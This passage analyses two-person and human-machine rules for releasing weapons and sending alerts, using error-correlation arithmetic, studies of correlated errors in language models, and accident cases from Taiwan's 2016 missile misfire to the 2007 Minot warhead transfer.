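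Conformity has a drawback, because when everyone has a veto the most reluctant person decides. If ten people must all agree and each independently wrongly refuses 5% of the time, they will fail to respond to about 40% of genuine attacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the 2016 paper, also points out that the 2016 authors concede the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying the principle to inventions or political dissent, where someone who ignores the majority may be right, and others can often undo the damage if that person is wrong. The objection carries less weight for nuclear weapons, because nobody can undo a launch.

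Two-person rules within each country don't remove the unilateralist's curse between countries. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states required two people to agree to a launch, any one of those states could still start a nuclear war.

### When two people make the same mistake

Two officers who share a screen and have the same training are unlikely to err independently. Let *a* be the probability that each officer wrongly approves, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the officers always err together. The probability that both wrongly approve is then *a*² + *r*·*a*(1 − *a*).

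The formula can be read as a mix of two cases. With probability *r*, the officers effectively share a single judgement, perhaps because both trust the same faulty sensor. Otherwise they judge independently. The chance that both are wrong is then *r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*a*², which is the same formula rearranged. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a study of organisations that combine humans and AI agents, models its AI agents' errors this way.

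Correlation also makes the officers' wrongful refusals overlap, so a pair misses fewer genuine attacks. The missed release rate when both must agree becomes 2*b* − *b*² − *r*·*b*(1 − *b*). With *a* = *b* = 5%, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | False release | Missed release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second person roughly halves the false release rate instead of cutting it twentyfold. A third person with the same source of error would reduce it only from 2.6% to 2.5%, and adding more people could never bring it below *r*·*a*, which is 2.5% here. Giving the second officer a different sensor would help far more if it reduced the correlation to 0.1. The specialists who checked the satellite data gave Petrov this kind of separate evidence.

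Deference correlates two people's errors, just as a faulty sensor does when both rely on it. If a lieutenant copies the captain's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, the error rates are the same as if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, even if the lieutenant has excellent evidence of their own.

### When the second person is worth having

Let *π* be the share of alerts that are genuine, *C*_F the cost of a false release and *C*_M the cost of a missed one. Compared with a single decider, a pair who must agree lowers the false release rate by (1 − *r*)·*a*(1 − *a*) and raises the missed release rate by (1 − *r*)·*b*(1 − *b*). The factor (1 − *r*) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so two people are better if:

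(1 − *π*) · *C*_F · *a*(1 − *a*) > *π* · *C*_M · *b*(1 − *b*)

If two people's errors are correlated, requiring both to agree before firing has a smaller effect, but correlation doesn't change whether that effect is good or bad. This holds only if the correlation is the same for both kinds of error, firing wrongly and wrongly holding fire.

If 0.1% of a missile crew's peacetime alerts are genuine (*π* = 0.001), then 100 of every 100,000 alerts are genuine. With error rates of 5%, one officer would cause 4,995 false releases and miss 5 genuine attacks, while two independent officers would cause about 250 false releases and miss about 10 attacks. The second officer prevents 999 false releases for each additional missed attack, so one officer would be better only if missing an attack were more than 999 times as bad as a false release. A failure to retaliate seems unlikely to be that much worse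 than starting a nuclear war by mistake, especially if other crews can still fire.

Someone who puts deterrence first could object that *π* isn't fixed, because an enemy who expects weak retaliation may be more likely to attack. This is a good reason to worry about crews that often fail to respond, but it is unlikely to outweigh a ratio of 999 to 1 unless the extra missed releases make an attack far more likely.

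A ship under attack faces the opposite situation. Suppose *π* = 0.9, so 900 of every 1,000 alerts are genuine. One operator would cause 5 false releases and miss 45 missiles. A pair who must agree would cause 0.25 false releases and miss about 88 missiles. Adding the second operator now reduces the total harm only if a false release is more than nine times as harmful as a missed missile. That may be true if an airliner could be mistaken for a missile, but not if the only other object nearby is an uncrewed drone.

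Under the formula, requiring two decision-makers to agree lowers the false release rate and raises the missed release rate, compared with having one. Letting either of them fire changes each rate by the same amount in the opposite direction, so whenever one of these rules is worse than having a single decision-maker, the other is better. Except in an exact tie, a single decision-maker is never the best of the three options. The case for one person must rest on something the formula leaves out, such as time, a shortage of people or the need for somebody to answer for the decision.

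Correlation between the operators' errors affects the choice when it differs between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A convincing false alarm might fool everyone who sees it, while officers might miss genuine attacks for unrelated reasons, such as a moment's inattention. If the correlation were 0.8 for wrongful approvals and 0.2 for wrongful refusals, the second operator on the ship would be worth adding only if a wrongful approval did at least 36 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, rather than nine times. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to groups of AI agents that accept or reject proposals.

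### The cost of delay

A second approval also takes time. Let *d* be the chance that the crew loses its opportunity to respond to a genuine attack while waiting for it. If the two judge independently, they are better than one person only if:

(1 − *π*) · *C*_F · *a*(1 − *a*) > *π* · *C*_M · [*b*(1 − *b*) + *d*(1 − *b*)²]

On the ship in the earlier example, one operator had time to approve three shots at fast missiles, while a pair working one after the other had time for one. If three missiles arrive together, the pair misses two of them, so *d* is two-thirds. The second operator is justified only if a false release is at least about 123 times as harmful as a missed one. If the operators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 243, because the second operator catches fewer of the first's mistakes but adds the same delay.

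Delay matters much less to the missile crew in peacetime. If waiting for a second officer means missing 1% of the chances to respond to a genuine attack, requiring two officers is still better unless a missed release is more than about 840 times as bad as a false one.

### Malice and collusion

An officer who wants to fire without orders doesn't need an alert, so the share of alerts that are genuine is irrelevant. The second key is also most effective in this case, because a malicious officer's colleague is probably loyal.

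Suppose there are 100 launch posts, and each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to fire without orders in a given year. If one officer at each post can fire alone, the chance of at least one unauthorised launch is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). If firing requires two officers, and each decides independently of the other, the annual chance is 1 in 100 million per post and about 1 in a million across all 100.

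Treating the two officers as independent understates the risk, because a malicious officer could persuade, bribe or threaten the other. If this works 1% of the time, the chance per post is about 2 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in 500,000 a year, since either officer could be the instigator. Across 100 posts, the chance is about 1 in 5,000 a year. Collusion therefore makes an unauthorised launch about 200 times as likely as it would be if the officers acted independently, but still about 50 times less likely than under one-person control.

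Nobody knows the true rate of malice, and Madansky's argument about clean records shows that it would be hard to measure. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk would be about 9.5% with single officers and 0.01% with independent pairs. The two-person rule is useful partly because it protects well even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

A second key makes sabotage easier, since either officer can refuse to launch. But if one officer refuses, a country with 100 launch posts loses the use of only 1% of them, whereas a single unauthorised launch could start a war.

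### Sagan's critique of redundancy

Engineers call the use of spare components redundancy. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop if one fails, and a launch centre with two officers can stay safe if one makes a mistake. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure. His argument also applies to people who check each other's decisions.

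One danger is common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail together. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a jumbo jet on which 40% of engine failures are violent enough to disable all the other engines. If each engine fails on 1% of flights, a plane with one engine loses all power on 1% of flights and a plane with two on 0.8%. With three engines the figure rises to 1.2%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit of another spare. In a launch centre, an officer could likewise defeat the whole arrangement, perhaps by stealing codes or overpowering a colleague, and each additional person with access adds to that risk.

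People may also take less care when they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. Suppose a careful officer working alone wrongly approves 5% of false alerts. Two independent officers would still do better unless carelessness raised their individual error rates above 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage disappears once each errs just over 9% of the time. Two officers who share the same evidence can therefore lose the benefit of a second decision-maker through a fairly small decline in care.

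Sagan called the remaining danger overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because a safeguard seems to allow it. He thought it helped explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal, but the cold weakened both seals. Military leaders who trust the two-person rule might similarly keep more weapons on alert. If the rule halves the chance that an alert leads to a false release, doubling the number of alerts cancels the gain.

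The design writer Don Norman added a fourth danger in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). If a safeguard gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers will find a way around it, such as propping open a locked door with a waste basket. A missile crew that has to fetch a second person for routine maintenance is tempted to do the same.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend heavily on how much shirking he assumed. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, until six guards are useless. Bunn changed one assumption: each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The group's effectiveness then rises well above the peak in Sagan's version and never falls to zero.

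For a launch crew, the step from one person to two matters most. If the guards' chances of stopping an intruder are independent, two guards are 84% effective under Sagan's assumption and 87% under Bunn's, so adding the second guard helps in both cases. The results differ mainly for larger groups.

Bunn also pointed out that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-man rule, which is one of the best protections against a disloyal guard. Russia's nuclear weapon guards use a three-man rule. Bunn wanted to settle the question of shirking with data from mock attacks on nuclear sites, since no one can deduce the strength of these effects from first principles.

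Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three dangers in a computer simulation of a growing guard force. As the force grew, common-mode errors, caused here by terrorists who had infiltrated the guards, eventually made security worse. Shirking wasted effort and deepened the decline. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline on its own, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation assumes that the number of guards grows while the ability to supervise them stays the same, which is plausible for a rushed expansion but not for a crew of two.

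According to Ghaffarzadegan, other critics of Sagan's framework included Yellman, who thought it overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Apostolakis's objection doesn't apply to launch officers who each hold a key, since either of them can stop a launch alone.

### A machine as one of the two keys

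A computer could be one of the two decision-makers, so that a weapon fires only if both it and a person approve. Designers can choose how much evidence the computer needs before it approves, which *The hybrid confirmation tree* treats as an advantage of pairing people with machines.

Suppose a human operator wrongly approves 5% of false alerts and wrongly refuses 5% of genuine ones. A computer set to approve easily wrongly approves 20% of false alerts but wrongly refuses only 1% of genuine ones. If both must approve a release and they judge independently, the false release rate is 1% (0.05 × 0.20) and the missed release rate is just under 6%. Adding this fairly poor computer therefore cuts the operator's false releases by a factor of five and raises missed releases by only about one percentage point. A second human with the same 5% error rates would cut false releases further, to 0.25%, but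 raise missed releases to 9.75%.

This works only if the operator judges independently of the computer. Suppose the operator sees the computer's answer first and copies it 80% of the time. The false release rate then rises to about 16%, more than three times the rate for the operator alone. The designers made the computer lenient because they expected the operator to catch its mistakes, but the operator now catches few of them. If there is time, hiding the computer's answer until the operator has decided would avoid this problem. Experiments are needed to measure how often people copy a machine.

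The default also matters when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose the operator misses the deadline on 20% of alerts and otherwise judges independently of the computer. With a human in the loop, no answer counts as a refusal, so the false release rate is 0.8% but the missed release rate is about 25%. With a human on the loop, no answer counts as approval, and both rates are about 5%. The supervised weapon would make false releases about as often as the operator would alone, even though a false release officially requires two failures.

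A third party can resolve disagreements. *Recursive Organization Improvement* describes an arrangement in which a proposal goes ahead if the reviewers agree with it, and otherwise a separate human decides. With the lenient computer and two independent human operators, this would give a false release rate of about 2% and a missed release rate of about 0.3%, both well below the 5% rate for one person alone. The crew would need the second human for about 23% of false alerts and 6% of genuine ones.

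### Different machines with the same errors

Replacing the human with another computer would save time, but two copies of the same software with the same sensor data will usually give the same answer. The correlation is then close to 1, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Software from a different company ought to be more independent. There is little public data on weapons software, but researchers have tested this idea on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

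*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. An army that bought the two best systems on the market might therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

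Newer models have similar problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had been independent and each right only 70% of the time, a majority would have been right on at least 95% of questions. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

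Some pairs of models are more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how much a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. They compared these results with the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of questions. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much correlated failure beyond chance as the pairs that wrote most alike. A buyer could use such a test to choose a second system, although the relationship was modest and the most dissimilar pairs still shared errors.

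*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models that forecast 568 events. That probably overstates how much the models shared mistakes, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, and the outcome was the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, although neither had been misled.

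None of these figures fits directly into the formula for two keys. On a multiple-choice question, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, but when the only choice is whether to fire, two wrong answers are always the same. The relevant figure for that choice is how often both systems fail on the same alert. Exam questions are also very different from radar tracks. The studies do show that buying from different suppliers is not enough to make errors independent, so a military would have to measure the correlation on its own targets.

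### A fleet that shares one flaw

Correlation also matters when many machines can each fire on their own authority. Suppose 100 drones each encounter a ferry, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking it for a warship. The expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.1, whether or not the drones' errors are correlated.

Suppose a fleet of drones encounters 100 ferries and has a 0.1% chance of mistakenly attacking each one. If the errors are independent, there is about a 9.5% chance of at least one mistaken attack, and more than two are very unlikely. If all the drones run the same software with the same hidden flaw, and the ferries look alike, there is a 99.9% chance that the drones attack none of the ferries and a 0.1% chance that they attack all 100. The shared flaw makes an accident less likely but far larger. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the identical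 fleet is much worse for a government that could apologise for sinking one ferry but might start a war by sinking 100.

When drones run identical software, testers who find a flaw in one have found it in all of them, and a single update can repair the whole fleet. Human crews make more varied mistakes, which may have to be corrected separately. But an enemy who discovers a decoy that fools one drone can use it against the rest.

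A commander can limit the damage from a mistake by sending the drones in small groups. If the first ten attack ferries and somebody notices before the next group leaves, the commander can ground the other 90. A saturation attack, which sends all 100 at once, would remove that chance.

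## Accidents under one-person and two-person release

The error rates in the examples so far are invented. Accident inquiries can't supply real ones, but they record who could act alone, which rules applied and what the people involved knew at the time. In four of the six cases below, one person acting alone did something irreversible: a petty officer in Taiwan, a missile operator in Iran, an emergency official in Hawaii and an airline pilot over the French Alps. In the other two, which involved American fighter pilots over Iraq and nuclear warheads in North Dakota, several people should have checked each other, but nobody stopped the mistake.

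### A missile launched from a harbour in Taiwan

On the morning of 1 July 2016, a small Taiwanese warship was docked at a naval base in Kaohsiung, preparing for an exercise. It carried four Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missiles. Central News Agency (2016), citing the defence ministry's investigation, reported that the petty officer in charge of firing, Chen Ming-hsiu, told his subordinates to connect all four to the ship's firing system. He set two of the missiles to combat mode, then left a more junior man, Kao Chia-chun, alone in the operations room to enter the target coordinates.

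Kao carried on through the launch procedure. Prosecutors concluded that he had been alone for up to seven minutes and had decided to practise without a supervisor, according to Space Daily's *Missile practice caused deadly Taiwan misfire*. He didn't notice that two of the missiles were live. One of them left the ship at 8:15, flew towards the Taiwan Strait and tore through a fishing boat about 40 nautical miles away, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three of his crew. China responded with a stern rebuke.

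Accounts differ on who removed the last physical barrier. The navy's chief of staff told reporters that Kao had accidentally connected unnecessary fire plugs, which carry the launch order to the missile (Taipei Times, 2016). In the other account, the plugs were connected on Chen's instructions.

Kao should not have been able to launch alone, and nobody claims that he had the authority to. The navy said on the day of the launch that he had not followed procedures and that no superior was present. According to the broadcaster PTS, the ministry's review also blamed the captain and the people responsible for the weapons for ignoring standard procedures. So the rules required a second person, but the equipment allowed Kao to fire without one.

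A second person would very probably have stopped this launch, because anybody who looked at the console and knew that the ship was still tied up in harbour had reason to object. But the obvious second person was Chen, who had made the missiles live and then left the room. A lock whose key somebody else held, or leaving the plugs out until the ship was at sea, would have been safer than a rule that depended on Chen staying.

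A court later convicted three men of causing death by negligence. Liberty Times reported that Chen, the absent supervisor, received two years in prison, longer than the 18 months given to Kao, who fired. The court held both men responsible, whereas defenders of a single decision-maker worry that two people can each avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

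In the early hours of 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews prepared for retaliation. One crew near Tehran had failed to align its mobile short-range missile launcher properly with north, so every direction on the launcher's display was wrong by about 105 degrees. Shortly after six in the morning a Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv with 176 people on board. As it climbed away from the airport, it seemed on the operator's screen to be flying towards the city from the south-west.

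The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. His orders were to wait for permission. Iran's final report, quoted in The Hill's *Iran blames air defense operator's error for downing of Ukraine jet*, states that he judged the target hostile "without receiving a go-ahead or response from the command centre". He fired two missiles about half a minute apart, killing everyone on the aircraft. An earlier Iranian report, described in WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), listed the misaligned system and the unauthorised decision to fire among the causes.

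This was nominally positive control, so the operator should not have fired if the radio failed. But he was still able to fire, and he did so when nobody answered.

A second person beside the operator might well have agreed with him, because both would have seen the same aircraft on the same misaligned display. Someone in the command centre with a list of civilian departures would probably have recognised a scheduled flight. The system already relied on the centre for this second check, but the link to the centre failed, so the check did not happen.

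A coded lock that opened only on a signal from the centre would have saved the airliner, but with the radio down it would also have kept the crew from firing at a real cruise missile. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second crosses 12 km, about the reach of such a launcher, in 48 seconds. Because that leaves very little time to restore contact, an army might decide to let the crew fire without authorisation.

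Iran's account comes from a government investigating its own armed forces. Canada lost 55 citizens in the crash. Its Transportation Safety Board had no power to run its own inquiry, although the board's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* records that it had been in direct contact with the Iranian investigators since learning of the accident. When the final report appeared in March 2021, the board's chair, Kathy Fox, objected that it described what had happened without adequately explaining why the operator made his mistakes or why the airspace stayed open during a military alert. Canadian ministers called the report incomplete and said it contained no hard evidence.

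A separate Canadian forensic team reported that June that it had found no evidence that anyone had planned the shooting in advance, but it put much of the blame on senior officials who had left civilian flights exposed to a nervous air defence force. This limits what the case can prove about one-person release, because Iran had an interest in blaming only one disobedient operator, who would then fit Elish's description of a human crumple zone. The basic sequence of events is fairly well established, since the Canadian team also thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It is much less clear how far his superiors had created the conditions for that mistake.

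### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to seek shelter at once and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". An official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American alert system, told the Senate that the message caused widespread panic (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

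The state's emergency agency was running an exercise during the handover from the night shift to the day shift. A supervisor played a recorded message by telephone to test the incoming staff without warning. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also included the statement that this was not a drill. One officer on the day shift sent the live alert to the public. He said afterwards that he had believed the attack was real. According to Next TV's *FCC*, the commission's investigators were not sure whether that was true or whether he had known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident.

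No rule required anyone else's consent. The software asked the officer to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he clicked yes. A prompt like this catches accidental clicks. But if the officer believed that a missile was coming, the same mistaken belief led him to send the alert and to confirm it, so the prompt was not an independent check.

A second person would almost certainly have stopped this alert, because the officer's colleagues had heard the recording and understood that it was a drill. The agency soon adopted a two-person rule, which requires two qualified officers to validate every alert and test. The rule adds little delay. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a 30-second check would take about 2.5% of that time.

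A two-person rule wouldn't have shortened the delay in correcting the false alert. The agency realised its mistake within minutes but took 13 minutes to publish an authoritative denial on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alert system (FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*). It had no plan for withdrawing a false alarm and no correction ready to send. Hawaii's own inquiry blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human factors for both the alert and the delay (NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*). The agency has since prepared a standard correction message. Requiring a second officer to approve that message would slow the correction, and one person ought to be enough to cancel an alert.

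### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official French inquiry, the captain left the cockpit at 9:30, probably to use the toilet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100, and the aircraft began a steady descent. Air traffic controllers called on three frequencies and the captain hammered on the door, but the co-pilot did not respond. Just over ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

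The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and no doctor had reported it to an aviation authority. On the outbound flight that morning, he had already selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while he was alone in the cockpit.

Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A crew member outside can enter an emergency code if the pilots don't answer, but a pilot inside can block it with a switch, because a hijacker might have forced somebody to reveal the code. The designers had worried mainly about attackers in the cabin, and the BEA noted that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

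European rules required only one qualified pilot at the controls, so the captain broke no rule by leaving. Airlines in the United States already brought in another crew member whenever a pilot left the cockpit. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended the same practice in Europe, and German airlines adopted it.

This is a much weaker arrangement than a pair of launch keys. Each pilot has a full set of controls and can crash the aircraft without anyone's consent. The second person is usually a flight attendant, who can't fly the aircraft but can open the door. The BEA also thought that somebody's presence might interrupt a suicidal person's narrowed thinking. It endorsed the rule cautiously, because a search of its own and international records since 1980 had turned up cases in which a second pilot was there and failed:

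- In 1982 the captain of a Japan Airlines jet pushed the control column forward with both hands just before landing while the co-pilot tried to pull it back. The aircraft fell into the sea and 24 people died.
- In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground with his co-pilot in the cockpit. All 44 people on board died.
- In 1999 an EgyptAir relief co-pilot, alone at the controls, put a Boeing 767 into a dive. The captain got back in and pulled up while the co-pilot kept pushing down, and 217 people died. Investigators couldn't determine the co-pilot's motive.

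The Germanwings descent lasted ten minutes, whereas the Japan Airlines captain acted so close to the ground that his colleague had only seconds to respond. If an attendant had opened the door early, the Germanwings captain would have had a good chance of recovering the aircraft, although a determined co-pilot could have fought back. A second person would probably have helped, but this is less certain than in the Hawaii and Taiwan cases.

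### How Europe dropped the cockpit rule and brought it back

In early 2016 EASA surveyed the industry on its recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit and received 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. The *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) therefore gives a weighted sample of 268, in which pilots count for less. In that sample, 165 did not find the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did and 22 had no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks mentioned security most often, followed by safety, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and distraction.

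The agency warned that the respondents might not be representative. Such a survey also measures what people think of a rule, not how many accidents it prevents. EASA nevertheless relaxed its advice in July 2016 and left each airline to assess the risks and decide.

German airlines gave up the rule the following year. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports that the airlines' association argued that swapping crew members meant opening the cockpit door more often and more visibly, which might help a hijacker. The association cited 1,074 hijackings since 1931, compared with four cases of pilot suicide. The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017) adds that the pilot was alone in the cockpit in only two of those four cases.

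The useful comparison is between the hijackings that a few extra door openings would cause and the disasters that a second person would prevent. The ratio of nearly 270 to 1 doesn't measure this, because most of the hijackings it counts happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and many ended without deaths. There was already some evidence about the risk from extra door openings. A European task force had noted in 2015 that airlines in many countries had long followed the procedure, and neither EASA nor its American counterpart knew of any security or safety incident that resulted from it.

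On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight to Seville left the cockpit, and the co-pilot suddenly became incapacitated 36 seconds after the door closed. The Spanish inquiry, CIAIAC's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), describes how he accidentally switched off one of the flight control computers and pressed a rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons, about the weight of 50 kg. The autopilot stayed on. A controller called three times and got no answer. When the captain returned, the normal door code didn't work, so he entered the emergency code. While he was waiting for it to take effect, the co-pilot, pale and sweating, managed to open the door.

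The aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with 205 people on board and nobody supervising it. Lufthansa had dropped the two-person procedure after deciding that "it did not increase the safety of its operation", according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). The Spanish investigators disagreed, writing that a second person could have noticed the illness, raised the alarm and let the captain in.

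In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the recommendation that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit during flight. The agency drew on experience in countries that require this, such as the United States, China and Japan, and concluded that the practice had not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. The recommendation is not binding, and an airline can do without the second person if it shows that other measures are equally safe. EASA also said the extra person should operate the door, avoid distracting the pilot or touching the controls, and know how to raise the alarm.

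The agency introduced the rule because of a suicidal pilot and restored it mainly because a pilot left alone might collapse. The rule is better suited to dealing with a collapse. A sick pilot doesn't resist when somebody opens the door, and two people are unlikely to collapse in the same ten minutes unless something such as bad air affects them both.

### Two F-15s and two Black Hawks

The accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994 is a hard case for people who trust a second opinion. Two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds when their radars showed two slow, low-flying aircraft. These were US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying 26 people, including British, French and Turkish officers and several Kurds.

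The fighter pilots first tried to identify the helicopters electronically. The Black Hawks were transmitting the wrong code for the zone, because nobody had told their crews that it differed from the one they used in Turkey. A second, encrypted system also failed to identify them reliably, and investigators couldn't determine why. The F-15 pilots then reported the contacts to an AWACS, a large radar aircraft whose crew was supposed to keep track of all aircraft in the area. The AWACS crew had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier that morning. But the controllers first told the pilots that they saw nothing at that position, then later said they had radar contacts there too, and nobody on board mentioned friendly helicopters.

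The remaining check was visual. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. From above and to the side, the Black Hawks' external fuel tanks looked somewhat like a Hind's stubby wings. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered "Tally two", meaning that he could see two aircraft, but the lead took it as agreement that they were Hinds. The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified them, but he had not said so over the radio. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter, about eight minutes after the first radar contact, killing everyone on board.

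Either pilot could physically fire without the other. The rules of engagement required them to identify a target before attacking it. The lead formally consulted the wingman by asking for confirmation, but only one of them had identified the helicopters. The wingman could have stopped the attack by admitting that he wasn't sure.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), pointed to the pilots' ranks. The lead was a captain, and his wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron but was flying in the subordinate position that day. The captain could assume that such an experienced officer would correct him if he was wrong, while the lieutenant colonel could assume that the lead knew what he had seen. Sagan warned about this kind of mutual reliance.

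A third person might not have helped. The AWACS had a large crew with better information than either pilot, and none of them spoke up. It might have worked better for the lead to keep his own answer to himself and ask the wingman what type of helicopter he saw. The wingman would then have had to name one or admit that he didn't know. There was time to ask, since the helicopters were slow and weren't attacking anyone.

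Afterwards the Air Force dropped its charges against the wingman and court-martialled one officer from the AWACS, who was acquitted. Defenders of a single decision-maker fear this outcome, in which so many people contribute to a mistake that a court convicts none of them.

### Six nuclear warheads flown to Louisiana

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and sending them to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana. The missiles hung in two groups of six. All twelve should have carried harmless training payloads, but one group still had nuclear warheads.

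Somebody had changed the list of missiles to be moved, but the people who collected them worked from the old one. After that, one check after another failed:

- The crew in the storage bunker didn't inspect all the missiles, although each has a small window through which the payload is visible.
- The crew that towed the missiles to the bomber didn't verify the payloads either.
- The staff who controlled movements of munitions failed to catch the mismatch in their records.
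- The bomber's navigator inspected only the group with training payloads.

The B-52 stood on the tarmac overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next morning and sat there for several more hours before airmen at Barksdale noticed the warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

The failure was in the release of weapons from storage. Nobody armed a warhead or tried to, and the Air Force insisted there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. No single airman had authority to send a nuclear weapon across the country, and the written procedures required several separate checks, but people skipped them. In 2008, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that attention to nuclear work had been declining for more than a decade.

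Suppose each of five checkers skips the inspection 10% of the time, independently of the others. All five would skip it once in 100,000 loadings. Now suppose the first checker is just as careful, but each later one relies on the people before them and skips the inspection 80% of the time when the previous checker has skipped it. The chance that all five skip it rises to about 4% (0.1 × 0.8⁴). These numbers are invented, but they show how a procedure with five checks can depend almost entirely on the first.

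The mistake also disabled other safeguards, because the guards and the two-person rule protect only missiles that airmen believe to be nuclear, and everyone took these for training missiles. More people of the same kind would probably not have caught the error. A fresh crew at another base caught it when they looked at the missiles for themselves.

### What an accident list leaves out

The count of these accidents, four with one person and two with several, is no evidence that two people are safer, partly because the cases were chosen to illustrate both arrangements. Even a complete list of accidents would mislead unless it included the number of times that nothing went wrong.

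Comparing the safety of one-person and two-person release requires the number of releases as well as the number of accidents. Suppose that people acting alone release something a million times and cause ten accidents, while pairs do so 10,000 times and cause one. The pairs have fewer accidents, but their rate is one per 10,000 releases, ten times the single operators' rate of one per 100,000. Armies don't publish release totals. In aviation, somebody could at least estimate how often a pilot sits alone in a cockpit, but disasters are so rare that one more crash would change the rate considerably.

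Prevented accidents are even harder to count. In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight to Las Vegas became incoherent, talked about religion and told his first officer that "things just don't matter". When the captain went to the toilet, the first officer had an off-duty captain brought into the cockpit and did not let his own captain back in. Passengers held the captain down until the aircraft landed in Texas. Investigators heard about this case because an aircraft full of passengers had to divert. They would never hear about a missile officer who notices a mistake because a colleague asks "Are you sure?"

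Even serious events can be missing from the record. The BEA had trouble finding earlier cases like Germanwings, and blamed people's reluctance to report them, a shortage of investigations, court proceedings and medical confidentiality. Military secrecy presumably makes the gaps larger. The public learned about Taiwan's missile because it killed a fisherman. If it had fallen into empty sea, the inquiry might have been much shorter, or secret.

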